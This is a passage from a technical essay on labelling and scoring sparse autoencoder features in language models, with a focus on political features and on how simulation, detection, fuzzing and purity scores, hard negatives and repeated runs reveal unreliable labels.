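The label "Donald Trump" is almost certainly too narrow for 1141. Its SAE reads the activity before the first layer, where the vector for a token reflects only that token and its place in the text, so the feature can't distinguish Donald Trump from Donald Duck at the token "Donald". The feature also promotes "Hillary" and "Barack", which suggests that its direction does have political associations, and many of the examples shown to the explainer were probably about Trump. The same question arises for 5-res-jb/4966, where one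 label names the political figure and the other only the name "Trump". That SAE sits deeper in the model, so the feature could in principle distinguish the politician from other uses of the word, such as "trump card".

The labels for feature 8941 may have the right topic but omit the political side. Neither mentions a party, but the seven people named in the feature's ten most promoted tokens are five Republican politicians and two of President Trump's appointees. This isn't enough to call it a Republican feature, because the most promoted token is "Democrats" and the names may reflect who was in the news when GPT-2's training text was collected.

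Labels can also be too broad. Neuronpedia gives another feature the labels "political figures, actions, and events" and "political actions and accountability". The tokens it promotes most are nearly all names of parties and their members, which neither label mentions, and "accountability" seems to come from the explainer overinterpreting a few passages. A vague label may still be accurate, because the feature fires on 3.26 percent of tokens.

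Smaller differences can still affect a finding. In one Neuronpedia pair, the first label refers to "interactions" between Republicans and Democrats and the second to "tensions", which adds a claim about conflict. For 10-res-jb/11925, both labels mention opinions about Donald Trump, but only the first specifies that they are positive as well as negative. A user looking for hostility to Trump could easily think the second label matches.

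Agreement between explainers doesn't make a label right either. Both labels for feature 1305 are about left-wing politics and closely resemble the typical label quoted at the start. But the token it promotes most is "hander", as in "left-hander", ahead of "wing", and it also promotes "brain". The feature may respond to the word "left" in any sense. This could be tested with a sentence about a left-handed pitcher, or with one about socialism that doesn't use the word "left".

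### Labels drawn from the weights

Promoted tokens need no corpus, because they come from the model's own weights, the numbers fixed in training. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, use them as the main evidence about a feature. They give every token in the vocabulary two scores:

input score = r · e

output score = norm(d) · u

Here r is the feature's row in the encoder and d is its direction. The vector e represents the token as an input to the model, and u represents it as an output. The function norm rescales d as the model does before predicting a token. A high input score means the token tends to switch the feature on, and a high output score means the feature promotes the token.

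Liu and Deng then check whether a feature's ten highest-scoring tokens belong together. To pass, the tokens must have similar spellings and similar vectors, and the scores must concentrate on a few tokens. With output scores, an average of 24 percent of features per layer passed in Gemma-2-2B and 26 percent in Gemma-2-9B. These shares depend on cutoffs that Liu and Deng chose partly by inspection, but the results mostly matched a separate language model's judgments of whether the tokens formed a coherent group (Cohen's kappa 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement).

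The features that passed also affected the output as predicted. When Liu and Deng switched one off, the score of its top token usually changed far more than when they switched off a comparable feature that had failed. The passing feature caused the larger change in 88 to 100 percent of pairs, depending on the model and layer.

A corpus can't bias this method's choice of examples, and the method would expose a mistake like the one suspected in 1305. But about three quarters of Gemma's features fail the test, and political ones may fail more often than most. A feature for "Republican", "Republicans" and "republican" would pass easily. A good feature for economic policy might cover "taxes", "welfare" and "regulation", and could fail because their spellings differ. A feature for numbered points with cited statistics has no characteristic word.

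How well the method works also depends on the layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, hardly any features pass on input scores after the first third of the model, and the share passing on output scores rises above half only at the last layer. Tam's SAE reads layer 18 of 32, where the weights would give some information about what a feature promotes but little about what triggers it.

In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) also start from the feature's direction but get a sentence instead of a list of tokens. They insert the direction into a language model's activity and train the later layers to describe it. The trained model can label features it wasn't trained on, including those of other SAEs, so labelling a new feature doesn't require choosing passages. However, if the training descriptions came from ordinary explainers, any tendency to leave out the political side could carry over to the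 new labels.

### Revising a label with counterexamples

A first label is often a reasonable guess that nobody has tried to refute. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples from Neuronpedia. One feature had a label about web development instructions, but texts written to match the label didn't activate the feature at all. It responded to the programming language Dart. The other had a label about third-person singular verbs but responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. Someone could check the label "left-wing political ideologies" in the same way, by writing twenty sentences that fit it and counting how many activate the feature.

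In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) add a search for counterexamples, which are sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but do not activate the feature. If a label fits such a sentence, it is too broad. Their explainer then refines the label in repeated, branching rounds, so it can follow more than one candidate. Each label has separate components because a feature may respond to several unrelated things. Ma and colleagues report that the branching search and the component format both improved the labels, and that the counterexamples exposed biases in existing methods.

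For example, the explainer might first label a political feature "criticism of immigration policy". If the search then finds Democratic attacks on family separation that fit the label but don't activate the feature, the explainer can narrow the label to "calls for stricter border controls". Passages that don't activate the feature can only show that a label is too broad. To show that a label such as "Donald Trump" is too narrow, the search also needs to find passages that activate the feature but don't fit the label, and these are most likely to be among the weaker activations.

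*SAGE* (2025) gives more of this work to the explainer, making it an agent that proposes several labels, tests them against the SAE and revises them over several turns. This suits political features, where topic, party and style are often competing explanations of the same passages. But the agent still has to come up with the right explanation to test. If it never considers format, for example, it won't test for it.

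There is reason to expect that a simpler explanation of a feature will often be the correct one. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (2026) examines features that seem to detect reasoning. In a simplified mathematical setting where a behaviour takes many forms but reliably comes with a fixed verbal cue, the pressure to use few features can preserve the cue and suppress the rest. Political stances also take many forms and come with stock phrases. A feature that appears to represent opposition to abortion may respond mainly to "pro-life". The counterexamples should therefore include text that expresses the same view without the phrase and text in which an opponent uses the phrase.

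### Telling a bad feature from a bad label

Sometimes no revision will help, because the feature has no single pattern to describe. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a system to distinguish faults in the feature from faults in the explainer. They applied it to all 16,384 features of an SAE at layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each labelled every feature. The system shows where the three labels agree, how well each one scores, and twenty passages that activate the feature, taken from across the range of activation strengths.

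Three interpretability researchers then compared pairs of features with similar directions to see whether each pair split one concept arbitrarily. Next they judged whether the labels fit the passages and, where they didn't, decided why. Each researcher assigned final categories to between 85 and 106 features by hand in about two hours, and a classifier extended those judgments to the rest. The table shows the share of features in each category.

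| Category | Where the fault lies | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-Explained: the labels fit the passages | Nowhere | 51.3% | 46.2% | 44.7% |
| Noisy Activation: the passages share no pattern | Feature | 43.5% | 45.0% | 46.5% |
| Incoherent Splitting: two features divide a concept arbitrarily | Feature | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Missed Syntax: the labels omit a shared word form or similar surface pattern | Explainer | 0.4% | 7.2% | 5.0% |
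| Missed Context: the labels omit a shared topic, domain or tone | Explainer | 4.5% | 1.5% | 3.6% |

All three experts attributed most failures to the features. If they are right, a better prompt would fix only a small minority of the bad labels, and the rest would require a better SAE. Automatic scores alone would not have revealed this. Kim and colleagues also tried assigning the categories from scores and similarity measures without human judgment, but that procedure classified 58 percent of the noisy features in a reference set as Well-Explained.

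The exact percentages deserve little weight, because nearly all of them come from the classifier. Kim and colleagues compared the results with 233 features that one of them had categorised more slowly, with help from Claude Opus 4.8. On a measure that counts every category equally, where 1 is a perfect match, the experts' judgments scored between 0.60 and 0.65, while the classifier's scored between 0.23 and 0.29.

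The experts' finding about noise may not hold for political features either. A reader looking for a shared topic would probably have called Tam's feature 32143 noisy, because its tweets share only a format. One expert said that surface patterns were easier to overlook than patterns of meaning.

A label that names the right topic but no political side would presumably count as Missed Context. This is one of the categories the experts differed on most, and each expert assigned it by hand only two or three times, so DECODE can't show how common this fault is.

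The order in which the experts read the evidence also affected their judgments. The second expert read the models' shared descriptions first, searched the passages for the pattern described, and later had to reverse three judgments. The other two formed their own ideas from the passages first and didn't have this problem. Someone checking a label like "Republican criticism of immigration policy" should read the passages before the label.

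## Scoring a label by simulation, detection and fuzzing

In automatic scoring, the scorer replaces the human reader and predicts from the label alone how the feature behaves on passages the explainer did not see. For political labels, the choice of passages matters at least as much as the choice of score, because a vague label and a precise one lead to the same predictions about most text.

### Simulation

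Bills and colleagues introduced simulation in May 2023. The scorer predicts the feature's strength on every token, and the score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and actual strengths:

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²]

Here a is the actual strength on a token, p is the predicted strength, the bars mark averages, and the sums run over all the tokens in all the passages. If the actual strengths on five tokens are 0, 0, 6, 3 and 1, and the scorer predicts 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0, the score is 0.88. Predictions half as large would get the same score, because correlation doesn't depend on scale.

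*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a typical version of simulation scoring. GPT-4 writes a label from five of a feature's strongest 64-token passages, with activation strengths rounded to whole numbers from 0 to 10. GPT-3.5 then uses the label to predict the strengths in five other strong passages and five random ones. Even the random passages must each contain some variation in strength, so the feature fires somewhere in all of them. A label therefore loses no points for also fitting a great deal of text where the feature is inactive. For this reason, EleutherAI describes simulation as biased toward recall, meaning that labels score well for covering the activating text, with little penalty for covering too much other text.

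Most of the early labels were poor by this score. Bills and colleagues labelled 307,200 neurons, and fewer than 1 percent of the labels reached 0.8.

A label can also get part of its score without locating the right tokens. For 400 of OpenAI's neurons, Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, gave every token in a passage the same prediction, the neuron's true average strength in that passage. These predictions scored 0.288 on average, while GPT-4's token-by-token predictions scored 0.160. A label as loose as "political text" could therefore score fairly well by separating political passages from the rest. Chen doesn't consider this a defect, since a good label should identify the right passages, but recommends also reporting the correlation within passages. This means subtracting each passage's average from its actual and predicted strengths and correlating what is left.

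Simulation is easier to defend for comparing methods than for scoring a single label. When Cunningham and colleagues dropped the strongest passages and tested only on random ones, the scores fell sharply, but SAE features still scored higher than the alternatives. The usual mix of passages therefore inflates a label's score but doesn't necessarily change which method scores highest.

### Detection and fuzzing

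In October 2024, Paulo and colleagues proposed treating a label as a yes-or-no classifier. An SAE feature is silent on nearly all text, so knowing when it fires matters more than knowing how strongly. In detection, the scorer reads whole passages and says which ones activate the feature. A common way to summarise its answers is balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of activating passages accepted + share of silent passages rejected)

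Guessing would score 0.5. Paulo and colleagues tested each label on 100 passages that activate the feature and 100 that don't. They took ten of the activating passages from each tenth of the feature's range of activation strength. This sampling exposes labels that hold only for the strongest activations. For a label like Tam's "social justice advocacy on abortion and guns", the acceptance rate in each tenth would show at what strength the label stops holding.

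Fuzzing, unlike detection, requires the scorer to find the tokens responsible for the activation. The scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and says whether the marks are in the right place, and the same formula turns its answers into a score. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a design in which half the passages have correct marks, a quarter are activating passages with the marks in the wrong place, and a quarter are non-activating passages with random marks.

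The misplaced marks are useful for political features because they change which tokens are marked while the topic stays the same. One feature in that paper fired on a sentence quoting "a San Francisco Democrat", but it activated most strongly on "said", "statement" and "in". The explainer labelled it as speech attribution and formal markers, and the label scored 0.84 on detection and 0.76 on fuzzing. Someone who read that sentence without the marks would probably have thought "Statements by Democrats" was just as good a label.

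Fuzzing also has a loophole, because the number of marks in a passage can reveal whether the feature activated. Chen examined 1,001 scoring runs that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 GPT-2 features, and found an average of 3.6 marks in passages where the feature was silent and 1.9 in passages where it activated. Given the number of marks in the silent passages, a rule that only counted marks reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the labels.

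The models weren't necessarily counting marks. When Chen gave both kinds of passage the same pattern of marks, the counting rule did no better than chance, but the score of Llama 3.1 70B, the only original scorer available for retesting, changed by just 0.001. Matching the marks is still an easy precaution. Another is to score each feature a second time with another feature's label. In one of Chen's simulation tests, the average correlation was 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. For a political feature, the second label should come from another political feature, since a label about cooking would be too easy to beat.

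Paulo and colleagues also compared the scores with human judgment by having people rate how well 81 labels described particular passages, 700 in all. The last column below gives the rank correlation between these ratings and each score. The costs assume 100 passages per feature at 2024 prices, with Llama 70B as the scorer for the first three.

| Score | What it tests | Cost per 100,000 features | Correlation with human ratings |
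|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicted strength on every token | $3,600 | 0.60 |
| Detection | Whether a passage activates the feature | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | Whether the marked tokens are the right ones | $676 | 0.69 |
| Embedding | Similarity between the label and the passage | $50 | 0.32 |

Fuzzing does best here, but the rating scale ran from "not related to the text" to "describes the activation of the tokens", with no option for a label that is too broad. A rater could reasonably have given the label "political criticism" full marks on a Republican attack on Biden. Agreement with these raters is therefore weak evidence that a score catches excessive breadth, the most common fault in political labels. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) also found fuzzing unreliable under every change of set-up they tried.

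### Embedding and purity

Embedding scoring takes the least compute because no model has to write answers. A small model turns the label and each passage into vectors, and the score is the chance that a random passage that activates the feature lies closer to the label than a random passage that doesn't. This helps weed out very poor labels, but I don't expect it to separate stances well, because texts for and against a border wall share most of their vocabulary.

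Purity, from Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, starts from the feature's activity instead of the scorer's predictions. A language model rates natural passages 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly they express the label, and the passages rated 1 drop out. The rest go in order of the feature's strength, and the score is their average precision:

AP = Σ (rⱼ − rⱼ₋₁) × pⱼ

At each point in the list, p is the share of passages so far that fit the label, and r is the share of all fitting passages found so far. Suppose the label is "Republican criticism of Biden" and the list has a Republican attack first, a Democratic attack second and another Republican attack third. Then p is 1 at the first fitting passage and 2/3 at the second, so purity is the average of the two, 0.83. It is below 1 because the feature fired more strongly on the Democratic attack than on one of the Republican ones.

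### A worked example

The feature in this example and its numbers are invented. The feature fires on Republican criticism of the Biden administration but not on Democratic criticism of Trump. Label A is "political criticism" and label B is "Republican criticism of the Biden administration". The scorer tests both labels by detection, first against random web text and then against Democratic criticism of Trump.

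| | Label A | Label B |
|---|---|---|
| Activating passages accepted | 95% | 90% |
| Random passages accepted | 3% | 1% |
| **Balanced accuracy, random passages** | **0.96** | **0.945** |
| Democratic criticism of Trump accepted | 90% | 5% |
| **Balanced accuracy, Democratic criticism** | **0.525** | **0.925** |

Against random text, label A scores (0.95 + 0.97) / 2 = 0.96, higher than the better label. This is because the scorer accepts a few more activating passages when it doesn't have to identify the speaker as a Republican, and because random text contains so little political criticism that the label's vagueness barely lowers its score. Against Democratic criticism, label A scores (0.95 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.525, which is barely better than guessing.

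A very small share of difficult passages is enough to reverse the ranking. If 4 of every 100 silent passages were Democratic attacks on Trump, label B would score slightly higher on average. With 10 in 100, it would lead by 0.943 to 0.917.

Balanced accuracy also hides false alarms when a feature is rare. Suppose this feature activates on 1 passage in 1,000. In 100,000 passages of web text, the scorer using label A would accept 95 of the 100 passages that activate the feature and about 3,000 that don't, so only 3 percent of the accepted passages would activate it. With label B, the figure would be about 8 percent.

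In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 ways of scoring labels by making a correct label too narrow or too broad and checking whether the score fell. Only five measures passed, including Pearson correlation and F1, which combines precision (the share of text fitting the label that activates the feature) with recall (the share of activating text that fits the label). Correlation failed when they computed it on the usual mix of random passages and passages that activate the feature most strongly. The correlation formula used in simulation is therefore sound, and the problem is the choice of passages.

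### Building hard negatives for political features

A hard negative is a passage that resembles the activating ones but leaves the feature silent. Each kind exposes a different mistake. For the invented Biden feature, a set might include:

| Kind of passage | Example | Wrong label it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Same issue, other party | A Democrat blames Trump's tariffs for rising prices | "Complaints about inflation" |
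| Same politician, other stance | A Republican governor thanks Biden for disaster aid | "Mentions of Biden" |
| Same register, no politics | A customer lists an airline's failures, with dates and figures | "Itemised accusations" |
| Another country's parties | A British Conservative attacks a Labour government | "Opposition criticism of a government" |

Where possible, each passage should differ from the activating ones in only one respect. Democratic criticism of Trump changes both the speaker's party and the target, so it can't show whether label B needs the word "Republican". The label "criticism of the Biden administration" would pass the same test. To distinguish the two labels, the set should include passages in which Democrats criticise Biden, for instance over the withdrawal from Afghanistan.

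Whoever builds the set needs to run every candidate passage through the model before using it. If the feature fires on a Democrat's criticism of Biden, that passage isn't a negative example, and the label is too narrow. Discarding such passages without reporting them would hide the best evidence against the label, so the results should include the share of candidates that activated the feature. They should also include the acceptance rate for each of the four kinds of passage, because an average could hide a complete failure on one.

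Congressional tweets are a convenient source because the author's party is known. Random tweets from Congress are also much harder negatives than random web text, since many of them are political criticism. The TwinViews pairs supply opposed stances on the same issue, but the paired statements also differ in style, as Fulay and colleagues noticed.

Comparison passages can also come from other features in the dictionary. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 hand-labelled features and found only 235 different labels, with "plural nouns" attached to 101 features. Detection can't expose this, because a label that fits a hundred features can score well on each of them. For each feature, McCann proposes finding the neighbours that fire on the most similar sets of passages, then pairing a passage that activates only the feature with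 one that activates only a neighbour. The score is how often the scorer, given the label, rates the first passage as the more likely match.

Tam's features 9036, "anti-Biden attack rhetoric", and 27699, "Republican opposition framing", would make a good pair for this test. McCann hasn't run it. With eight neighbours and four pairs for each, it would take roughly 32 times as much compute as ordinary detection. A low score would be ambiguous, because the label may be too vague or the SAE may have split one concept between two features that no label could distinguish.

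Random passages are still useful for testing whether a label excludes the ordinary text that makes up most of any corpus, which a set made only of political arguments can't test. But they shouldn't be the only test, and Paulo and colleagues themselves say that the choice of silent passages needs work. Small samples also remain common. In October 2026, *Sparse Transformer* scored each neuron's label on 10 active and 10 silent passages. If 1 passage in 200 criticises Trump, ten random passages would include such criticism only about 5 percent of the time.

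### Labels that score well and predict badly

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested where 300 neurons in GPT-2 XL fire, out of the roughly 1,700 whose labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8. For each neuron, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the label and put them into sentences. A second set of sentences came from a search for text that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the activating words fitted the label.

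Average precision was 0.64, so about a third of the text that fitted a label failed to activate the neuron. Average recall was 0.50, so half of the text that activated the neuron didn't fit the label. The average F1 was 0.56. Within this high-scoring group, labels with higher simulation scores did not tend to have higher F1 scores (the correlation was −0.1).

The paper explains the gap with the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is labeled "year 2000 and 2001". Five passages that strongly activate the neuron and five random ones will almost never include "2001", so the label can score perfectly although half of it is wrong. The label "criticism of Biden or Trump" could score well for the same reason on a feature that fires only for Biden.

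This test was stricter than the claim Bills and colleagues made for simulation. They claimed only that labels scoring above 0.8 account for most of a neuron's strongest activity, whereas the test counted any activity above zero. Neurons often fire weakly on unrelated text, which lowers recall. SAE features are inactive far more often, so they might do better. The low precision is harder to excuse, and an auditor depends on precision when using a political label to guess which prompts will activate a feature.

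### Finding which part of the pipeline failed

A single low score doesn't reveal whether to rewrite the label or give up on the feature. *FADE* combines several scores for this purpose. Besides purity, it has a measure of the label's effect on the model's output, called faithfulness, and two measures with the same formula:

score = |2P − 1|

P is the chance that a text expressing the label activates the feature more strongly than a text that doesn't. The clarity score compares texts that a language model writes from the label alone with random texts. The responsiveness score takes both kinds of text from a natural corpus. If P is 0.9, the score is 0.8.

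| Pattern | Likely fault | Example from *FADE* |
|---|---|---|
| Low clarity, high responsiveness and purity | The label is close but not specific enough | "Belt", for a feature that fires on "under someone's belt" |
| Low responsiveness and purity | The label is too broad | Feature 10647 |
| Low purity alone | The feature responds to several things and the label names one | Feature 7657 |
| Low clarity and purity | The feature fires on one word and on much unrelated text | A feature for "each" |

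If a political feature has high purity but low clarity, its label may be incomplete. For example, the feature might fire on real Republican attacks but not on attacks that a language model writes from the label, because the real ones share something the label leaves out, such as an itemised format.

Puri and colleagues also checked labels for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that another group had optimised for simulation. The 10% of labels with the highest simulation scores had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness than the rest, and worse purity. For SAE features in Gemma 2 2B, replacing Neuronpedia's labels with new ones raised average clarity from 0.43 to 0.57 and average purity from 0.60 to 0.69. The old labels were therefore partly at fault, which is more hopeful than the conclusion of Kim and colleagues' experts, who mostly blamed the features. But Puri and colleagues had used *FADE*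 to tune the prompts for the new labels, so part of the gain may come from fitting the prompts to the test.

How partial matches are handled is a particular concern for political labels. GPT-4o mini, the default rater, agreed with the larger GPT-4o on only 45 percent of the passages that GPT-4o rated as partial matches. Dropping these passages makes the scores less noisy, but it also removes texts on which a political label might fail, such as a tweet expressing regret about one of Biden's decisions and praise for another.

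### High scores from models that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia language models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. Such a model can't write a sentence or represent a political position, yet in many settings its features had fuzzing scores similar to those from the trained model. But the scores fell to about chance in a control that gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared.

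The control suggests that labels for random models score well because these models still give each token a consistent vector. An SAE can therefore find a feature that fires only on "Biden". "Mentions of Biden" is then a correct label, and its high score is justified. The features from random models did tend to fire on one or a few tokens, while those in the later layers of trained models covered more varied text.

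*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly reports that SAEs with random components in place of learned ones scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. The scores measure only whether a label predicts when a feature fires, so they could still be right about individual labels despite both results. But a high score can't show that the model has learned a political concept. A simple check for a stance label is to count how many different tokens the feature fires on. If nearly all its activity falls on "Biden", a label about criticism goes beyond the evidence, even if it scores well.

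### Features that miss text they should match

Detection takes its activating passages from text on which the feature has already fired, so it provides little evidence about relevant text that fails to activate the feature. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested for such misses in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They gave GPT-4.1-mini fifteen activating passages for a feature, had it write ten similar ones, and measured how many of the new passages activated the feature. They left the label out of the prompt so that a bad label couldn't cause a miss. In early trials, adding the label had made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, apparently because many labels were too general.

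In a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the tested features had interpretability scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. The passages seem to have been fair tests. People compared the new passages that failed to activate a feature with real passages that did, and judged 79 percent of the failed ones indistinguishable from the real ones. They judged 83 percent of further real examples indistinguishable.

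About 94 percent of the high-scoring features fired on more than half of the new text, which is reasonable support for the usual scores. But this figure may overstate the dictionary's sensitivity, because Tian and colleagues had to exclude 79 percent of the features they sampled, either for firing too rarely or for failing on shortened versions of their own examples. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger dictionaries, where narrower features may fire in some cases that a general feature would otherwise cover.

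For a political feature, the same test can use new Republican attacks on Biden about subjects the original passages didn't cover. If the feature fires on attacks over inflation and the border but not on equally harsh ones over student loans, the label "Republican criticism of the Biden administration" is too broad, even if it passed every hard negative.

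## Repeating the scoring to see whether the result holds

A label's score comes from one run, with one corpus, one sample of passages, one explainer and one wording of the label. If a second run with different choices gives the same feature a very different score, neither score is good evidence about the feature.

In July 2026, van der Ben and colleagues tested how often this happens. They used SAEs for two models, Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B, and scored labels by simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. In each experiment they took about 250 randomly chosen features and changed one thing.

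| What changed | Versions |
|---|---|
| Corpus | The Pile (the SAEs' own training text), C4 (web pages), Wikipedia, and computer code from GitHub |
| Draw | Five random samples of ten passages from the feature's 100 strongest |
| Explainer | Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini |
| Paraphrase | The original label and three rewordings |

Gemini Flash did all the scoring. A new corpus or draw also meant a new label, because the explainer saw different passages.

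### Measuring agreement between runs

The intraclass correlation (ICC) compares how much features differ from each other with how much a single feature's score changes from run to run:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

An ICC of 1 means that each feature gets the same score every time. An ICC of 0 means that the differences between features' scores are all noise. Van der Ben and colleagues call an ICC of at least 0.75 good and one below 0.5 poor.

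Here is an invented example with three features. The first draw is the same in both cases, and only the second draw differs.

| Feature | First draw | Second draw, steady case | Second draw, unsteady case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

In the steady case, the estimated variance is 0.061 between features and 0.003 within them, so the ICC is 0.95. In the unsteady case, the variance within features is 0.063 and the ICC is −0.29. The ICC can be negative because the estimate of variance between features subtracts what noise alone would produce, which here is larger than the observed differences between features. The average score is 0.6 in every column, so averages alone would not reveal the problem.

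People who want a shortlist of features need to know whether the same ones come top each time. The Jaccard index divides the number of features that two lists share by the number of different features on them. Its lift compares this with chance:

lift = Jaccard index / (k / (2N − k))

Here k is the length of each list and N is the number of features in the pool. Suppose two top-ten lists from a pool of 200 share three features. They contain 17 different features, so the index is 3/17, or 0.176. The index expected by chance is 10/390, or 0.026, so the lift is 6.9.

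### Which scores held up

The table gives the ICC for Pythia first and Apertus second.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

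Detection did best overall and held up well when the explainer changed. But no score was reliable across draws, which is worrying because a draw is an arbitrary choice that most people make only once. Fuzzing was poor throughout, even when only the wording of the label changed. One likely reason is that its averages were all between 0.51 and 0.57, close to guessing, so there was little real difference between features to measure.

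The top-ten lists were even less consistent. For simulation and detection, lists from two draws of passages shared fewer than one feature on average. A list of "the ten best-explained partisan features" could therefore change almost completely if someone sampled the passages again. The top ten can differ even when the ICC is good. The two explainers' detection scores on Pythia had an ICC of 0.75, but their top-ten lists shared only one feature.

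The scores are unsteady partly because the test is small. Detection used ten activating and ten silent passages per feature, so one changed answer moves a score by 0.05. That is about as large as the typical spread between features across draws, and it also produces many ties. Paulo and colleagues used 100 passages of each kind. A test of that size would cut this sampling error by about two thirds, so the scores might look considerably steadier.

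The figures for simulation across draws may also be too pessimistic. Average scores were mostly steady, but Pythia's average simulation score ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 across the five draws. Chance can't plausibly explain such a large swing in an average over 239 features. Apertus had nearly the same highs and lows in the same draws, so something probably affected all the features in a draw together, such as a shared random seed. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, warn that the simplest form of the ICC, which van der Ben and colleagues used for draws, is misleading when whole runs shift together. But a uniform shift wouldn't change which features score highest, and the lists of top features for simulation still agreed no better than chance.

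Some evidence, however, suggests that the rankings are fairly stable. When Chen scored GPT-2 features by simulation on two differently built sets of passages, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.73. Chen kept each label fixed, so the rankings may be steadier when only the test passages change than when the labels change too.

Van der Ben and colleagues also compared three SAE designs, which affected the scores much less than the choices in the table did. A higher average score in one paper than in another therefore doesn't necessarily mean a better SAE. The researchers don't claim their results hold for every set-up. They used one scorer, two explainers of similar size and one layer per model, with between 100 and 267 features in each condition. The scorer also wrote the paraphrases, which may have inflated the paraphrase results. The study had no political subset, so the size of the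 problem for partisan features is unknown.

### Similar labels can have different scores

The scoring needs to be repeated even if each run produces a similar label, because a score depends on the test passages as well as the label. For one Pythia feature, three of the five draws led to the same label, "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", but the simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01.

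The usual measure of similarity also gives scores that are too high. It turns each label into a vector and compares directions, with 1 meaning identical. One Apertus feature got labels about titles and headings, the ends of phrases, passive constructions and assembly language, depending on the corpus, yet their average similarity was 0.81. "Republican attacks on Democrats" and "Democratic attacks on Republicans" would probably score even higher because they share nearly all their words, although they predict opposite things.

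Agreement between runs is also limited evidence, because every run may share the same flaw. Chen found that 91 percent of the activating passages in a sample from Neuronpedia peak at the middle token. Predicting a peak there, without using any label, gave an average correlation of 0.73 with the actual activation strengths. Repeating the test on passages cut in the same way would reproduce this result. Similarly, two explainers may agree because they have the same political slant.

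### From tweets to speeches or news

A change of corpus is harder to interpret than a new sample from the same corpus, because a feature may really behave differently in another kind of text. Van der Ben and colleagues describe a feature whose label on the Pile was about products, services and technical processes, with a simulation score of 0.81. On Wikipedia the label became "Disclosures, revelations, or directives" and the score fell to 0.44. The feature may respond to something that takes a different form in an encyclopedia.

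That explanation is much less convincing for the Pile and C4, which are both mostly general web text. The features with the highest simulation scores on one corpus were still no more likely than chance to score highest on the other. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that much of the difference between corpora is sampling noise.

Political language depends on where people use it. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) describes a model that estimated the partisanship of members of Congress from two-word phrases in their speeches. Its estimates correlated at 0.85 with the real values for speeches it hadn't seen, but the patterns did not carry over well to television news. A feature that Tam found in congressional tweets could have the same problem. Feature 32143, for example, fires on numbered points and cited statistics, which a politician might put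 in a tweet but not say aloud in a debate.

A researcher can tell a real difference from noise by scoring the feature on two separate samples of tweets and on a sample of speeches. If the score differs as much between the two samples of tweets as between tweets and speeches, there is no good evidence that the feature depends on the kind of text. If it differs much more between tweets and speeches, and does so again with new samples, the label should name the corpus, as in "attacks on Biden, in tweets".

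As with labelling, a feature drops out if it never fires in the new corpus. Of the 258 Pythia features that fired in the sample from the Pile, only 215 fired in the Wikipedia sample. Similarly, a ranking based on speeches would silently leave out any political feature that fires only on tweets.

### Checking 200 political features

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a stability check, which repeats the scoring with one factor changed. They recommend changing the draw first because it is the easiest to change. The scores pass if the ICC is at least 0.5 and the lift is at least 2.

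For 200 political features, five draws would mean writing and scoring 1,000 labels. Detection with 200 passages per label would cost about $12 at the prices Paulo and colleagues reported in 2024, so cost is not a good reason to skip the repeated draws. Each draw should have the same number of hard negatives of each kind. Otherwise a vague label could do well in one draw because that draw had few attacks by the other party.

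The researcher then calculates the ICC over all 200 features and the lift for each of the ten pairs of draws. The ICC is worth calculating both with and without a penalty for shifts that affect a whole run, as Liljequist and colleagues do. If the ICC is clearly higher without the penalty, the runs differ systematically and the researcher should find out why.

The threshold for the lift is too low for a pool of this size. With 200 features, two top-ten lists that share a single feature have a lift of 2.05, so the check would pass even if nine of the ten features changed. Reporting how many features the lists share is more informative.

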